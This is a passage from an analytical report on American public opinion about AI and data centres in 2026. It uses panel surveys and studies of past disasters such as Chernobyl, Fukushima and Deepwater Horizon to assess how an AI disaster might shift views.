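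The autumn brought warnings from industry leaders and an election campaign in which data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on, were a prominent issue. Later polls give very different impressions of how much voters cared:

| Date (2026) | Pollster | What respondents said | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov | Cygnal | AI was what drove their vote | 1% | Mills |
| Oct | NBC News | AI data centres are the country's most important issue | 3% | Reason |
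| Oct | Gallup | Data centre construction is extremely important to their vote | 30% | EconoTimes |
| Oct | AP-NORC | AI is among the most important issues in their vote | 35% | EconoTimes |
| Nov | Exit polls | Data centres were a major factor in their vote | Over 50% | CBS News |

The figures come from Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026), Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). The low figures come from polls in which people had to choose between AI and other issues, and the high ones from polls in which they could call many issues important. In the AP-NORC survey, 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the war with Iran and 35% AI, so the average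 respondent named more than three of these five issues.

About a third of Americans therefore seem to consider AI important, but very few put it first. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about 4 in 10 voters called the economy the country's most important issue and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy. Some concern about AI may be hidden in answers about the economy. Reason, a libertarian magazine that supports data centres, points out that voters object to them mainly because they might raise electricity prices. Someone worried about electricity prices could well choose "cost of living" from a list of issues.

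Voters did act on their views when they could vote directly on data centres. Mills reports that the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests in November. These places aren't typical of the country, since a measure is most likely to reach the ballot where people are already arguing about a project. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor whom Mills quotes, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas that passed restrictions.

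The same views had less influence on which candidates people chose. In the exit polls that CBS News describes, most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Similarly, in Cygnal's poll, the respondents who ranked AI last among their reasons for voting also listed AI companies among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on.

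A disaster could quickly make AI a more important issue to the public. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, compares AI with the Supreme Court's 2022 decision to end the constitutional right to abortion. He says polls had long shown that ending the right would be unpopular, but not how badly Republicans would suffer once it happened. This is only one example, chosen because opinion did shift, but it shows that an issue's low ranking before an event can be a poor guide to its ranking afterward.

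### The same people, four months apart

The best evidence on how firmly Americans hold their views on AI comes from Annenberg's two surveys in 2026. Of the 1,330 people interviewed between 17 February and 20 March, 1,241 answered again between 16 June and 19 July. Only 7% dropped out, which is unusually low for a panel survey, so dropouts can't have distorted the results much.

| | Expect AI's impact on the US to be negative | Oppose new data centres in their area |
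|---|---|---|
| Feb–Mar, all respondents | 41.9% | 48.9% |
| Jun–Jul, all respondents | 39.5% | 60.6% |
| Average change among the same people, in points | −1.4 | +12.5 |
| 95% confidence interval for that change | −5.1 to +2.3 | +9.0 to +16.1 |
| Test–retest correlation | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in later answers that earlier answers account for. For AI's expected impact, the correlation is 0.64, so winter answers account for about 41% of the variation in summer answers. The rest comes from changes of mind and noise over four months without an AI disaster. For data centres, the correlation is 0.55, so the share is about 30%.

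These shares mean that forecasts for individuals are imprecise. A forecaster who guessed the national average for everyone would have a typical error of one standard deviation. Using each person's winter answer reduces that error by less than a quarter, to √(1 − 0.41), or about 0.77 of a standard deviation.

Many people also changed their answers even though the overall result stayed about the same. If the correlation of 0.64 also applied when dividing people into those who expected a negative impact and everyone else, about 10% of adults would have stopped expecting harm between winter and summer, and about 8% would have started. The true numbers are probably higher, because merging several answers into two usually lowers the correlation.

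The figure of 0.64 may also slightly overstate how firmly people hold their views. It covers only 1,089 of the 1,241 people, presumably because the other 12% answered "not sure" at least once. If so, since 9% were unsure in winter and 8% in summer, only about 5% were unsure both times, and roughly 7% had an opinion in one survey but not the other.

But 0.64 isn't low for survey answers. Annenberg also asked how often people had used AI in the past month, and the correlation for that was 0.66. People's expectations about AI's impact were nearly as consistent as their reports of their own behaviour, although some of the change in reported use must have been real, as people started or stopped using AI between surveys.

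### How noise limits a forecast

Measurement error, the noise in people's answers, makes their attitudes look less stable than they are. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people, with the rest being noise. If reliability is the same in both surveys and the noise in one is unrelated to the noise in the other, then:

observed correlation = reliability × stability of the underlying attitudes

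The observed 0.64 is consistent with very different levels of real stability:

| If reliability is | Stability of the underlying attitudes | Later attitudes explained by earlier attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (no noise) | 0.64 | 41% |
| 0.85 | 0.75 | 57% |
| 0.75 | 0.85 | 73% |
| 0.64 | 1.00 | 100% |

In the last row, nobody changed their mind and all the apparent change was noise. Two interviews with each person aren't enough to tell which row is right. Bartels could correct his 1980 campaign figures only because he had three rounds of interviews, so a third Annenberg survey of the same people would be very useful.

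A forecaster can't use the higher percentages directly, because they describe the link between underlying attitudes, and a survey provides only answers. If reliability is 0.75, winter attitudes would explain 73% of the variation in summer attitudes, but winter answers would explain only 55% of it (0.73 × 0.75). Winter answers would explain 41% of the variation in summer answers, which also contain noise. Averaging each person's answers to several questions about AI would help, since much of the noise would cancel out.

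A disaster could make these forecasts worse by changing people's underlying attitudes. If stability fell from 0.85 to 0.60 and reliability stayed at 0.75, the correlation would be 0.45, and winter answers would explain only about 20% of the variation in later ones. Both numbers are invented for illustration. Still, 41% is a sensible upper limit for a forecast based on this one question, unless the disaster made people's answers more consistent than usual.

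This limit matters much less for predicting the national percentage than for predicting which people will be most negative, because answers that are too negative by accident are largely balanced by answers that are too positive.

### Why views on data centres moved

Opposition to local data centres rose by about 12 points in four months, and all of the rise was in strong opposition. Strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%, while the share who were somewhat opposed fell from 18% to 16%.

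Other pollsters found even more opposition. In a Gallup poll in May, 70% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). In September, Quinnipiac University found 72% opposed and 21% in favour, EconoTimes reports. Annenberg asked about "new data centers" without mentioning AI and let people answer "neither", which 25% did in the summer. Many of those people would probably take a side if they had to, and their opinions are likely to be among the weakest.

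Persily argues that wider anxiety about AI influences how people see data centres. This anxiety may explain some of the opposition to them, but it doesn't explain the increase very well. If it did, opposition should have grown most among people who were already wary of AI. Instead, it grew by 12 points among both heavy and light AI users, and by 11 among people who had not used AI in the past month. It grew by 16 points among people aged 65 and over, who were less pessimistic about AI than any other age group in the winter.

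More likely, many people had only just begun to think about data centres. Reason describes them as practically a non-issue as late as 2025. People can also judge a proposed data centre by its likely effect on their electricity bill, water and view, so a news story or campaign leaflet gives them something definite to react to. Tamilla Triantoro of Quinnipiac University told EconoTimes that AI faces a test of public acceptance "when it acquires a physical address".

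The question about AI's impact on the whole country over ten years is far more abstract. People can answer it from a general feeling about technology, which a single news story is unlikely to change much. That would explain why answers to the abstract question were more stable, even though people understand the concrete one better. The comparison involves only two questions, so the cause could be some other difference between them, such as how much news coverage each subject received.

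People could turn against data centres without becoming more negative about AI. Coppock and Green (2022) looked for "dynamic constraint", where a change in one opinion leads to changes in related ones, and found none even in a sample of political elites. If politicians and activists can change one view without changing related ones, it is not surprising that the wider public can too.

The new opposition looks lasting. It was still there in the November votes, and arguments did little to weaken it in focus groups run by Brent Buchanan, Cygnal's chief executive. According to Mills, when Buchanan told participants that data centres support services such as GPS navigation and Netflix, some replied that those services already worked fine, so they saw no need for more data centres.

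An AI disaster would also raise concrete questions, such as whether hospitals should keep using the system that failed or whether its maker should be allowed to release another. Opinion on these could move by 10 points or more while opinion on general questions about AI stayed almost the same. Since nobody knows in advance which use of AI will go wrong, a useful baseline would need questions on many specific uses, including ones that few people have thought about.

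## How prior views shape the reaction to an accident

Nearly everyone will already have some view of AI when an accident happens, and that view may affect what they conclude from it. Researchers disagree about how. Some expect the opinions of worried and unworried people to shift in the same direction, while others expect them to grow further apart. A third group thinks political leaders' reactions matter more than the accident itself, and a fourth looks at what the government does afterwards. These accounts predict different changes in overall poll results and in the gaps between groups.

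### When everyone reads the accident the same way

The simplest account treats an accident as evidence that everyone weighs alike. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, then gives the size of the change. It works with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely an accident would be if a belief were true than if it were false. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance that advanced AI can't be controlled, and a worrier thinks there is a 60% chance. An accident then happens that both consider three times more likely if AI can't be controlled than if it can.

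| | Chance before | Odds before | Odds after | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 20% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 43% |
| Worrier | 60% | 1.5 | 4.5 | 82% |

Both rise by more than 20 points, and the gap between them hardly changes, going from 40 points to 39.

The gap can also widen or narrow. With the same ratio, people who start at 5% and 20% end up at 14% and 43%, so the gap grows from 15 points to 29. People who start at 60% and 90% end up at 82% and 96%, so the gap halves. In each pair, the ratio between the two people's odds stays fixed. In the second pair, for example, the worrier's odds are six times the sceptic's both before and after the accident. A widening gap in percentage points therefore doesn't by itself show that two groups interpreted an accident differently.

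A yes/no poll could miss these changes. If people call themselves worried when they put the chance above 50%, neither the sceptic nor the worrier changes their answer. A ratio of 3 moves people above 50% only if they began above 25%, so the number calling themselves worried rises only by the number who began between 25% and 50%. A baseline that records only "worried" or "not worried" can't show how large that group is.

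### When people read it differently

Suppose instead that an AI system managing part of a power grid starts disconnecting substations, and engineers shut it down within an hour. The worrier still uses a ratio of 3 and rises to 82%. The sceptic takes the quick shutdown as proof that the safeguards worked, and so considers the episode slightly *less* likely if AI can't be controlled than if it can, with a ratio of 0.8. The sceptic's odds fall from 0.25 to 0.20, a chance of about 17%. The gap between them grows from 40 points to about 65.

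This is an example of biased assimilation, in which people read the same evidence as support for what they already believed. The sceptic isn't necessarily unreasonable, since a successful shutdown is some evidence that people can control AI. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, note that even people who follow Bayes' rule can polarize if they disagree about how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis. The reaction is biased when people pick whichever reading suits them. If the sceptic would also have dismissed a failed shutdown as a freak event, neither outcome could have raised their estimate of the risk much.

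In the best-known experiment on biased assimilation, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave college students who supported or opposed the death penalty the same mixed evidence on whether it deters crime. On average, supporters reported becoming more supportive, and opponents reported becoming more opposed.

In *Biases in the Assimilation of Technological Breakdowns*, Plous (1991) described experiments in which supporters and opponents of a technology read identical accounts of breakdowns that had stopped short of catastrophe. Supporters focused on the safeguards having worked, while opponents focused on the breakdown having happened at all. Each side tended to come away more convinced of its original view.

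The power grid example follows the same pattern, but an AI disaster might not, because it is hard to argue that the safeguards worked after many people have died. Sceptics could still blame a careless operator, a hacker or one bad company, and decide that the disaster is not evidence about AI in general. With a ratio of 1, the sceptic would stay at 20% while the worrier rose to 82%. The 62-point gap would be almost as wide as when the sceptic felt reassured. A pollster would have to check whether the sceptics' average had fallen to learn whether anyone had felt reassured.

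### How often people move in opposite directions

Later experiments suggest that evidence seldom shifts people's views in the opposite direction. Guess and Coppock ran three experiments in which they measured people's views, randomly assigned the participants to see different information, and then measured their views again. The participant numbers below include the corrections in *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)*.

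- **Gun control:** 2,122 Americans from a nationally representative sample saw evidence that gun laws reduce deaths, evidence that they don't, or nothing.
- **Minimum wage:** 1,169 online volunteers watched two videos for or against a higher minimum wage, one of each, or two neutral ones.
- **Death penalty:** 686 online volunteers, nearly all with clear views, read two research reports adapted from those of Lord and colleagues.

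Across the three experiments, Guess and Coppock made 24 estimates of how a type of information affected supporters or opponents. In 23 of them, the group's views moved in the direction of the information, although only 11 were statistically significant. For example, compared with seeing one video from each side, seeing two videos against a higher minimum wage lowered the wage that people preferred by $0.70 among opponents of an increase and by $1.70 among supporters, whose views the videos challenged.

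The size of the change often differed between groups. Replacing two reports against the death penalty with two in favour raised support by 0.68 points on a 7-point scale among people who already supported it, but by only 0.23 among opponents. Both groups' belief that the death penalty deters crime rose by about one point. Opponents apparently accepted the evidence about as readily as supporters did but gave it less weight in deciding whether to support the death penalty. After an AI disaster, people could likewise accept that the technology is more dangerous than they had thought and still not support a ban.

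These results are weaker evidence about accidents than the count of 23 out of 24 suggests, because each report or video clearly pointed one way, whereas biased assimilation of an accident depends on people disagreeing about which way it points. The closest match is the group that read one report on each side of the death penalty, as the students had in 1979. Compared with people who read two inconclusive reports, supporters in this group were 0.19 points more favourable and opponents 0.06 points more favourable. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, and the two sides show no sign of moving in opposite directions.

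One result from the minimum wage experiment could be a sign of polarization. People who watched one pair of opposing videos gave answers that varied more than those of people who watched neutral videos (a standard deviation of $4.28 versus $2.77). But Guess and Coppock point out that opinions can also spread out when people move in the same direction by different amounts.

The gun control experiment took place about ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando, Florida, during a national argument about guns. Information had little effect on either side's preferred policies, although the evidence against gun laws lowered support for stricter laws by about 7 percentage points among people who had favoured them. The experiment doesn't show how the shooting changed opinion, because everyone in it had already heard about the shooting.

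Other researchers have found some cases of backlash. Guess and Coppock cite a study by Nyhan and colleagues in which correcting a myth about vaccines made vaccine-averse people less willing to vaccinate, a result that was replicated. They also cite Wood and Porter, who tested 36 corrections of political falsehoods and found backlash against only one. Guess and Coppock suspect backlash may be more common where opponents routinely insult each other. On balance, sceptics seem more likely to react weakly to an AI disaster than to be reassured by it, except perhaps after a near miss.

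### What leaders say

Most people will learn about an AI disaster from the news, where politicians and experts will be explaining what it means. In Zaller's theory of public opinion, people who follow politics closely are the most likely to hear these elite cues, and they mostly accept those from their own side. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare summarise the theory's two main predictions. If leaders agree, support for their position rises with political awareness (the mainstream effect). If they disagree, the best-informed people on each side are the furthest apart (the polarization effect).

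*The mainstream and polarization effects* (Zaller, 1992) uses a speech by President Richard Nixon as an example of agreement. In 1971 Nixon, a Republican, unexpectedly announced wage and price controls, and commentators of all political leanings approved. In a survey of political activists that happened to be under way, support for controls among Republicans jumped from 37% to 82% almost overnight, while support among Democrats, who already tended to favour controls, hardly changed. Gallup polls showed support in the general public rising by about 10 points over the following weeks. The jump among Republican activists was probably due more to loyalty to Nixon than to inflation, since prices had not changed overnight.

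The same event could have a very different result if leaders disagree. In AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. Suppose that, starting from these figures, one in five people who disagree with their party's leaders on this adopt the leaders' view after a disaster. The one-in-five figure is invented, and the example treats the parties as equal in size and leaves out any direct effect of the disaster.

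| | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Average (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the disaster | 76 | 54 | 65 | 22 |
| Both parties' leaders say AI is too fast | 81 | 63 | 72 | 18 |
| Only Democratic leaders say so, and Republican leaders deny it | 81 | 43 | 62 | 38 |

In the last row, the average falls by 3 points even though Democrats have become more worried. A journalist who saw only the average might conclude that the disaster had little effect on opinion.

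The Vietnam War went through both stages. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, recalls that Congress authorised military force in 1964 by 88 votes to 2 in the Senate and unanimously in the House of Representatives. Over the next two years, an antiwar message also began to reach liberals. The best-informed liberals turned against the war, while moderately informed liberals, who were still hearing mainly the louder pro-war message, became more supportive. That initial rise in support is hard to explain if liberals were simply reasoning their way towards opposition.

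Zaller now thinks his original theory exaggerated leaders' power. Politicians often choose a position because they expect voters to demand it later, so an apparent cue from leaders may partly reflect the public's own views. President John F. Kennedy privately expected to be driven out of Vietnam, but he believed Americans wouldn't re-elect him if he gave it up to the communists. After an AI disaster, leaders in both parties might call for strict rules because they feared being blamed for the next one. The resulting consensus would resemble the Nixon case, but public opinion would have caused much of it.

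People also resist cues on issues they care about. Zaller describes research by Carsey and Layman on the 1990s, when the American parties were taking clearer positions on abortion. Well-informed people who didn't consider abortion important tended to adopt their party's view, while some of those who did consider it important changed party instead. Because AI has low salience in 2026, many people would be open to their party's interpretation of a disaster. But if the disaster made AI personally important to them, they could become less likely to follow their party.

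The public's reaction also depends on who is speaking. Page, Shapiro and Dempsey compared changes in Americans' policy preferences with the content of television news in *What Moves Public Opinion?* News commentators, experts and popular presidents tended to move opinion towards their positions. Unpopular presidents did not, and special interest groups tended to move opinion away from theirs. If people see AI companies as a special interest, the companies' reassurances after an accident could backfire, especially since so few people trust the companies' leaders to begin with.

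### What the government does next

Support for new rules could fall after a disaster without anyone becoming less worried. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, argues that people asked whether they want "more" or "less" of a policy compare what they want with what they think they have. Once the government provides more, fewer people ask for more, much as a thermostat stops calling for heat when the room is warm enough. In his model:

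demand for more = preferred level of policy − actual level of policy

Suppose the typical person wants AI rules at 60 on a strictness scale from 0 to 100, and the actual rules are at 30. Demand for stricter rules is the gap between the two, or 30. A disaster raises the preferred level to 80, so demand rises to 50. Congress then passes a law that raises the rules to 70, and demand drops to 10. Demand is now lower than before the disaster, even though people want much stricter rules than they did then.

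Wlezien tested the idea on American public spending, using surveys from 1973 to 1991 that asked whether the government was spending too much, too little or about the right amount. The surveys covered defence and five social areas (big cities, education, the environment, health and welfare). Opinion shifted towards "too much" when Congress approved more money and towards "too little" when it approved less. He used the public's dislike of the Soviet Union as an indicator of how much defence spending people wanted. An AI disaster would have the same role, because it too could raise the level of government action people want before the government has done anything.

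The theory requires people to notice policy changes. Niskanen Center's *How does the public move right when policy moves left?* describes later research which found that newspapers and television usually signaled accurately where policy was heading, and that the public as a whole responded. Coggins, Stimson and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond the Thermostat*, think people pay less attention than that. In their view, most people know which party holds the White House and assume from this that government is growing under a Democrat or shrinking under a Republican.

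Coggins and colleagues show how a change in the president's party could swing a poll without anyone changing their mind. They imagine a public split equally among people who want more government than either party offers, people who want less than either offers, and people in between. Under a Democratic president, only the first group, 33% of the public, says the government should do more. Under a Republican, the people in between join them, and the figure doubles to 67%.

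This shortcut of inferring policy from the president's party works only on issues where the parties regularly take opposite sides. Coggins and colleagues developed 66 measures of opinion on specific policies and conclude that the thermostat fails on issues without steady party positions, such as space exploration and national parks. AI regulation may still be closer to these than to taxes or welfare. If so, people would probably infer little about AI rules from the president's party, but they could still notice a major law passed in response to a well-known disaster.

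Coggins and colleagues also argue that a war, a depression or a social movement can change what people want in absolute terms. They expect such changes to last, because a new president doesn't undo them. In the thermostat model, a disaster could permanently raise the preferred level of regulation while the demand for *more* regulation rises and falls. Annenberg's question on whether the government has done too little to regulate AI measures only that demand. If the share answering "too little" fell from 68% in summer 2026 to 45% after a new law, the public might have lost interest in regulation or might have got what it wanted. A question on whether AI companies should need a licence would help to distinguish these explanations, because passing a licensing law doesn't automatically change the answer.

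### Telling the accounts apart

More than one of these accounts could be right, since people might react to the event in the first days, to their leaders over the following weeks and to new laws a year later. But each explains some pattern that the others don't easily explain.

| Account | Topline | Gap between groups | Most telling observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared updating | Worry rises | Changes little, or changes only because of where people started | Sceptics and worriers both rise before leaders take sides |
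| Biased assimilation | Moves little, or rises less | Widens between sceptics and worriers | Sceptics' average worry falls |
| Elite cues, leaders agree | Moves towards the leaders' position | Narrows between parties | People who follow politics move most, after leaders speak |
| Elite cues, leaders disagree | Moves little | Widens between parties | The best-informed members of each party move apart |
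| Thermostat | Demand for more rules rises, then falls | Not predicted by the basic model | Demand falls after a law passes, while support for strict rules holds |

An overall approval figure would rarely be enough to show how prior views shaped people's reactions to an accident. Jones, Elgueta and Eiser (2015), in *Reconciling nuclear risk*, note that British polls showed only a muted and temporary shift in approval of nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident. People might all have become slightly more worried for a while, or supporters and opponents might have moved in opposite directions and nearly cancelled each other out.

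Panel surveys can separate these possibilities by tracking individual sceptics and worriers over time. For example, *The impact of accident attention, ideology, and environmentalism on american attitudes* used a baseline survey from early 2010 and later surveys after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and Fukushima to test whether changes in people's views of nuclear energy depended on their predispositions and their attention to the accidents.

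Biased assimilation and elite disagreement are the easiest explanations to confuse, because both widen the gap in opinion. AI is an unusually good issue for separating them, because party was only weakly related to worry about AI in 2026. Many Republicans were worried and many Democrats were not. If Republican leaders play an accident down and biased assimilation is at work, worried Republicans should still become more worried. If cues from leaders matter more, the worried Republicans who follow politics should become less worried. Researchers would have far fewer people who disagree with their party to compare on an issue like gun control, where most people already agree with it.

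Noise in the answers would make mild biased assimilation hard to detect. When the before-and-after equation uses the log odds of each answer, shared updating gives earlier views a weight of exactly 1. The weight in the power grid example is about 1.7 because the disagreement has grown. But noise in the earlier answers shrinks the estimated weight. If those answers had a reliability of 0.75, a true weight of 1.2 would appear as 0.9, and the public would seem to be converging when it was polarizing.

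A survey in the first two or three days after an accident could also capture people's reactions before party positions settle. Pollsters could then survey the same people again after leaders have spoken and once more after any new law. They can arrange the first survey in time only if they already have a panel with recent answers on AI.

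## What surveys before and after past disasters show

Researchers have occasionally had a panel survey under way when a disaster happened. Because nobody can plan for this, such studies are few, their samples are often small, and some of the "before" interviews took place more than a year ahead of the disaster. They are still the best test of whether people's views before a disaster predict their views after it. In every study in this table, researchers interviewed the same people before and after the event.

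| Event | People interviewed | Before the event | After the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Dutch citizens | 2 months | 1, 6 and 19 months |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | 69 residents of Washington State | 5 months | 1 month |
| Deepwater Horizon, April 2010 | 1,047 US adults | 19 months | 5 to 6 months |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | 463 Swiss residents | About 5 months | Under 1 month, and 7 months |
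| Fukushima, March 2011 | Swiss residents, by telephone | 15 months | 20 months |
| Sandy Hook, December 2012 | 1,066 US adults | Under 1 month | About 1 month |

Chernobyl and Fukushima were accidents at nuclear power plants in the Soviet Union and Japan. Deepwater Horizon was a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico that exploded, killing 11 workers and releasing an estimated 4.9 million barrels of oil. A gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut.

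### How far national opinion moved

The Sandy Hook shooting seems to have changed few people's views on gun laws. *Critical Events and Attitude Change* (Rogowski and Tucker, 2018) used a nationally representative panel whose December survey was under way when the shooting happened. Among people who answered before the shooting, 22.0% wanted a federal ban on handguns for everyone except the police, compared with 21.6% of those who answered later that month. Among the 1,066 people who answered before the shooting and again in January, support fell from 21.9% to 18.0%.

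Support for gun policies milder than a handgun ban also changed little. Between CNN polls in August and December 2012, support for six such policies rose by an average of only 2 points. The largest change was in support for banning semi-automatic assault weapons, which rose from 57% to 62%, and none of the six changes was statistically significant. Pew began interviewing three days after the shooting and also found "only modest change", according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Gun Control* (2012).

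Gallup's polls seem to contradict this. *How The Gun Control Debate Stalls Policy Progress* reports that support for stricter gun control in those polls jumped to 58% after the shooting and stayed near that level. The most likely explanation is that the word "stricter" makes the question relative, like the ones in Wlezien's thermostat model. In August, 96% of Americans already favoured background checks. Some of them could have started asking for stricter laws after the shooting without changing their minds about any particular law.

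Views on offshore drilling changed more. Members of an Associated Press and Yahoo panel answered the same question about it in September 2008 and between 17 September and 15 October 2010. Opposition rose from 24% to 35%, and the share who strongly favoured drilling fell from 44% to 20%. Since opposition grew by only 11 points, more than half of the 24-point fall in strong support must have gone into weaker support or no answer. A pollster who offered only "favour" and "oppose" would have missed most of the change.

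The oil spill probably didn't cause all of the 11-point rise in opposition to drilling. Monthly averages of other polls show opposition flat from April 2009 until the spill, much higher in April and May 2010, and nearly back to its old level by August, before the panel's second round. Some of the rise therefore probably happened in the winter of 2008–09, after a spike in petrol prices that had made drilling attractive. When a panel's first interviews take place 19 months before a disaster, changes in opinion that came before the disaster can be mistaken for its effects.

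The Fukushima accident affected public opinion very differently from country to country. Support for nuclear power and trust in it collapsed in Japan. Support also fell in Switzerland, Belgium and Italy, but it hardly changed in Britain. Switzerland is about as far from Japan as Britain is, so distance can't explain the contrast within Europe. In *Acceptance of nuclear power*, Siegrist and Visschers (2013) surveyed 463 Swiss respondents by post and found that the accident lowered acceptance. Poortinga (2014) concluded that any effect in Britain had disappeared within months, and that opposition fell after the accident.

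Poortinga quotes the British columnist George Monbiot as an example of someone who read the accident in the opposite way. Monbiot had been neutral on nuclear power, but the disaster made him a supporter. He argued that an earthquake and a tsunami had struck an old plant with poor safety features, yet as far as anyone knew, nobody had received a lethal dose of radiation.

Bauer's *The Fukushima Accident and Public Perceptions about Nuclear Power around the Globe* compares two explanations for such results. In an "event and effect" model, the accident itself moves opinion, while in a "challenge and response" model, the result depends on how each society responds to the accident. The second model more easily explains the difference between Britain and Switzerland. It also implies that a forecaster who knew each country's level of support in 2010 would still have needed to guess how its politicians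 and media would react.

### How long the change lasted

Several of these shifts faded within months. Opposition to offshore drilling ended up only a little higher than before the spill, and the share of Americans who considered the environment an important issue returned to about its earlier level. *The changing risk perception towards nuclear power in China*, by Chen, Zhou and colleagues, reports a repeat survey of one area three years after Fukushima. Acceptance of nuclear power had recovered, as had trust and people's views of its risks and benefits. Residents' factual knowledge had kept growing, so the recovery did not depend on people forgetting about the subject.

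The Dutch panel shows that researchers who stop measuring early can mistake a temporary recovery in attitudes for a lasting one. *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl* (1989) reports that attitudes were more negative one month after the accident and had partly recovered five months later. But at the end of 1987, more than a year and a half after the accident, the same people were more opposed to nuclear power than in any earlier round.

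After Chernobyl, respondents thought a catastrophic accident at a Dutch plant was far more likely than they had before, and their estimates kept rising until the end of 1987. Their view of how likely nuclear power was to bring benefits didn't change at first, but they came to think the benefits less likely over time. Their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe also became more strongly linked to their overall attitude. It looks as though the accident first changed what people believed about the risk and only later made that risk central to their opinion. However, many other things happened in those 19 months, and the study had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard of Chernobyl.

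News coverage may affect how long a shift lasts. In *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima*, Kristiansen, Bonfadelli and Kovic (2018) followed Swiss opinion from 2012 to 2014. They note that less than a year after the accident, the media were again covering the benefits of nuclear power about as much as before, while still giving its drawbacks a lot of attention. Swiss residents who had become more negative in March 2011 would have been hearing arguments for both sides again by early 2012.

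Even when a disaster changes public opinion, ordinary politics can change it more. From 1974 to 2011, an index of how much environmental protection Americans wanted was about 2.5 points (about half a standard deviation) higher in years with a major pollution event, all else being equal. When a Republican replaced a Democrat as president, the index immediately rose by about 3.5 points, as Coggins and colleagues' account would predict.

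People can remember a disaster long after their opinions have gone back to normal. In March 1999, Gallup asked Americans which nuclear plant had an accident 20 years earlier, and 38% named Three Mile Island without seeing a list. A later accident could bring such memories back.

### Whether earlier views predicted later ones

People's views on offshore drilling in 2008 helped predict, though imperfectly, who would oppose it after the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010. Respondents answered on a four-point scale from "strongly favour" to "strongly oppose". Among people of the same party, ideology, age, sex and so on, each step towards opposition in 2008 roughly tripled the odds of opposing drilling in 2010 (a logistic regression weight of 1.09, with a standard error of 0.18). If someone who somewhat favoured drilling in 2008 had a 30% chance of opposing it in 2010, a similar person who somewhat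 opposed it in 2008 would have had a 56% chance.

The 2008 answers also improved on predictions from other facts about people. A model that used party, ideology, the issues people cared about and their background had a pseudo-R² of 0.23, a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1. Adding the 2008 answers raised it to 0.35, a substantial improvement, although the two models cover slightly different sets of people. Anyone trying to predict individual reactions would do better to ask people about the technology than to rely on how they vote.

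People's answers before Chernobyl were a less reliable guide to their answers afterward. Lindell and Perry (1990), in *Effects of the Chernobyl Accident on Public Perceptions*, surveyed 69 people in southwestern Washington before and after the accident. They rated 18 aspects of a possible accident at a nuclear plant, such as its likelihood and how they felt about it. The two sets of ratings had a statistically significant correlation on only 10 of the 18 aspects. With 69 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.24 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so on the other eight, the earlier ratings explained less than about 6% of the variation in the later ones.

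Much of this instability may have been noise rather than an effect of the accident. The average changed significantly for only two of the ten ratings that did correlate. The two rounds were also six months apart, and few people have a settled opinion on something like how an accident's effects would unfold. Without a similar panel from a period with no accident, there is no way to tell how much of the instability Chernobyl caused. For comparison, Annenberg's question about AI's impact had a test–retest correlation of 0.64 over four months without a disaster.

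*The stability of nuclear attitudes after Chernobyl* (1990) found that general attitudes towards nuclear power were more stable than specific beliefs about it, which may help explain the weak correlations in Washington. A question about whether someone supports a technology sums up many beliefs, so an error in any one matters less. This is a reason to use broad questions when predicting who will be most hostile after an AI disaster.

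In the Dutch research, supporters of nuclear power had less stable attitudes than opponents. Part of the reason could be that if an accident pushes everyone toward opposition, supporters have more room to move, because strong opponents already give the most negative answer. But supporters also had more mixed feelings about the risks and benefits, and people with more mixed feelings tended to be less stable even when their attitudes were similar. How involved people were with the issue made no detectable difference after accounting for attitudes and mixed feelings.

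### Who changed

Researchers can't rely on people to report how a disaster changed them. In the Dutch panel, the change people reported was only weakly related to the change in their actual answers. After an AI disaster, pollsters will probably ask whether it has made people more worried about AI. Many will say yes, including some who were just as worried before, because the question suggests that answer. Pollsters can tell who changed only by comparing the same people's answers from before and after the disaster.

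Party predicted some of the change in opinion on drilling after Deepwater Horizon. Among people with the same 2008 answer and similar views and backgrounds, Republicans had about half the odds of Democrats of opposing drilling in 2010, though this estimate was barely statistically significant. The gender difference was larger, with women having about 2.3 times the odds of men. How much news people followed made no clear difference, even though nearly everyone would have learned about the spill from the news.

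Local dependence on the oil industry predicted views on drilling surprisingly well in 2010. In 2008, people in coastal counties with many oil-drilling jobs had the views on drilling that their politics and background would suggest, but in 2010 they were much more favourable to it than similar people elsewhere. Among politically moderate independents in offshore drilling counties, two more oil jobs per 1,000 lowered the estimated chance of opposing drilling in 2010 by about 17 percentage points for those who had somewhat favoured it in 2008, and by more than 30 points for those who had somewhat opposed it. A national sample of about 1,000 can't have included many people in such counties, so the exact figures are doubtful.

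This is probably because the spill made stricter rules a real possibility, and with them the loss of local jobs. Living in a county where oil came ashore had no clear effect on views once local industry was taken into account. A survey taken before the spill would not have shown how much local jobs would matter. People who earn their living from AI could likewise come to hold distinct views after an AI disaster, even if their views don't stand out now.

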